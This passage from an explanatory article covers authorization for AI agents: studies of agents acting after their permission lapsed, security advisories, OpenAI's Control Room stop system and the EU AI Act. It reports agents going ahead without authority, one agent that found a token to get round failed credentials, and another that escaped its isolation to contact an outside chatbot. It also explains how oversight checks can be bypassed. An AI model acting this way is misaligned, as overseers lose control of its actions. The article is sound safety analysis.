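A single approval must also meet all the conditions. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. A program that checks each condition separately finds an approval still in force (number 3) and a match with the current version (from number 4), so it lets the change through even though no approval still in force covers version 8.

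If one approval has lapsed but another complete one covers the same action, the change can go ahead. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, if the method's assumptions hold, no change goes through without a complete and current approval. Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, the check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

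According to Santos-Grueiro, two current frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved action without rechecking whether the approval or the outside world has changed. OpenAI's agent toolkit does look up the approval decision when the tool runs, and ties it to the particular request and its details.

### Seventeen published flaws

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. Thirteen concerned OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code.

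In five cases, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and OpenClaw ran the new version. In another case, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the rules.

In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with extra instructions that the approval window hadn't shown. A shorter time limit would not have prevented any of these, because the problem existed when the approval was given and did not come from a later change. We can't tell from the advisories how common either problem is, since they include only flaws that somebody found and published, and most come from one product.

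### What five models did when permission changed

In a separate study, Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. Five models each worked through 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to a service. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition.

Each task had two such changes, which gave 36 runs per model in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, it received a notice with the result of its preparatory step. In the third, it could use a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without authority:

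| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.)

The figures for runs without a signal make the agents look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools could have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in eight and Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

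The option to check the status helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. A notice can also come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, the model had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it.

Agents can also invalidate their own approvals. In a test with LangChain, each of the five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer applied, but LangChain still carried out the second change.

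Ordinary tests may not detect any of this. On three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, four of the models made a change every time even though permission for it had just expired. The benchmark gave them full marks because the database looked right.

The tasks were synthetic, and each model did each one only once per condition. The study is good evidence that agents act on lapsed permission, but a company can't use the percentages to predict how often its own agents will. As with fencing tokens, the service has to check the permission, however careful the agent is.

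### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent needs a fallback for when the service refuses a change. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed bugs in a program and then published the result. Their instructions said that if they lost permission to publish to the live system, they should publish to a test system for which they had separate approval.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did this four times after the owner had secretly withdrawn permission for the live system. Without a permission check, all 12 runs still published to the live system. With the check, 11 published to the test system and one stopped without publishing.

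Publishing to the test system was a predefined safe state that also kept the agents' work. The experiment doesn't show how well agents would choose their own fallback. When its credentials failed, the PocketOS agent also looked for another way to proceed and found the token.

### What the method assumes

Commit-time authorization works only if every protected change passes through the service that does the checking. An agent that finds another route, such as an interface it can access with a forgotten token, avoids the check. The policy must also list every fact that matters. If it doesn't require a backup, the service will delete the column even when none exists. The systems that issue approvals and report facts must also be secure and must not provide false information.

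When one organisation controls the approval and another controls the data, a single step can't lock both systems. The approval system instead issues a single-use reservation, which permits one exact change and expires after a short time. The data service accepts the reservation without checking again whether the approval still stands.

A reservation can therefore outlive the approval behind it. If its term is *τ* and each clock may be wrong by up to *ε*, the change can still go through as late as

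*τ* + 2*ε*

after the reservation was issued. With a 10-second term and clocks accurate to a hundredth of a second, an owner who withdraws permission immediately may have to wait 10.02 seconds to be certain that it has no further effect. Anyone who needs revocation to work at once has to connect the two systems more closely.

A shorter term reduces this risk, but the reservation may expire before the agent can use it. When Santos-Grueiro ran 16 workers in one program, they typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none of the 100-millisecond reservations succeeded. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95 per cent succeeded when the workers weren't competing for the same record.

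### OpenAI's 35-second stop

Sometimes people need to stop an agent completely, whatever permissions it has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a limit of 35 seconds for halting a research job's model output after an order to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which covers the company's research jobs.

According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a monitor that detects a problem sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse the request if somebody has ended that permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because these computers briefly store recent permission checks, so every job in effect runs on a very short lease.

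Control Room is also fail-closed. If it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the model produces no output for these jobs until Control Room is working again. One fault could stop all of OpenAI's most advanced research jobs at once, much as Service Control's crash disrupted Google's customers. Failing closed is probably the right choice for research, since an interrupted experiment wastes money and time but seldom endangers anyone.

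The stop affects the model but not the programs it has already started. If an agent has sent a command to delete a database, stopping the model's output doesn't cancel the command. The PocketOS deletion would have finished 26 seconds before the limit.

Most of the delay in stopping an agent can come after a person has begun to review the problem, as it did in an incident on 20 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an agent in training that used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. The 35-second stopping time in the report's title is about a third of one per cent of the total, which was up to 2 hours and 48 minutes.

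A faster switch does little about a delay like that, but changing the default can help. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI adopted a rule in August that a flagged process must stop if staff can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. The review in September took five times that long. Under the arrangements published in November, a job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so the review takes place while the model is idle.

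The volume of work is another reason for automatic stops. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each agent requested one approval an hour and a person took 8 seconds to answer, answering them all would keep 22 people busy full-time. Approval fatigue would probably set in long before the problem was solved.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require a stop control for some AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

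The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time for reaching it, so the designer has to decide both, as under the functional-safety standards. But the wording seems to rule out a button that simply ends the program at any point. In the migration example, a stop that left the names in two formats would halt the agent in an unsafe state.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but such plans are not mandatory in themselves.

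Whether either article applies depends on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit is generally high-risk, whereas one that reorganises a shop's database usually isn't, even though it could destroy the shop's records. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay the rules for listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the same changes, the rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

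A stop button is a form of veto, but Article 14 requires explicit consent in one case. When a high-risk system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as the face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.
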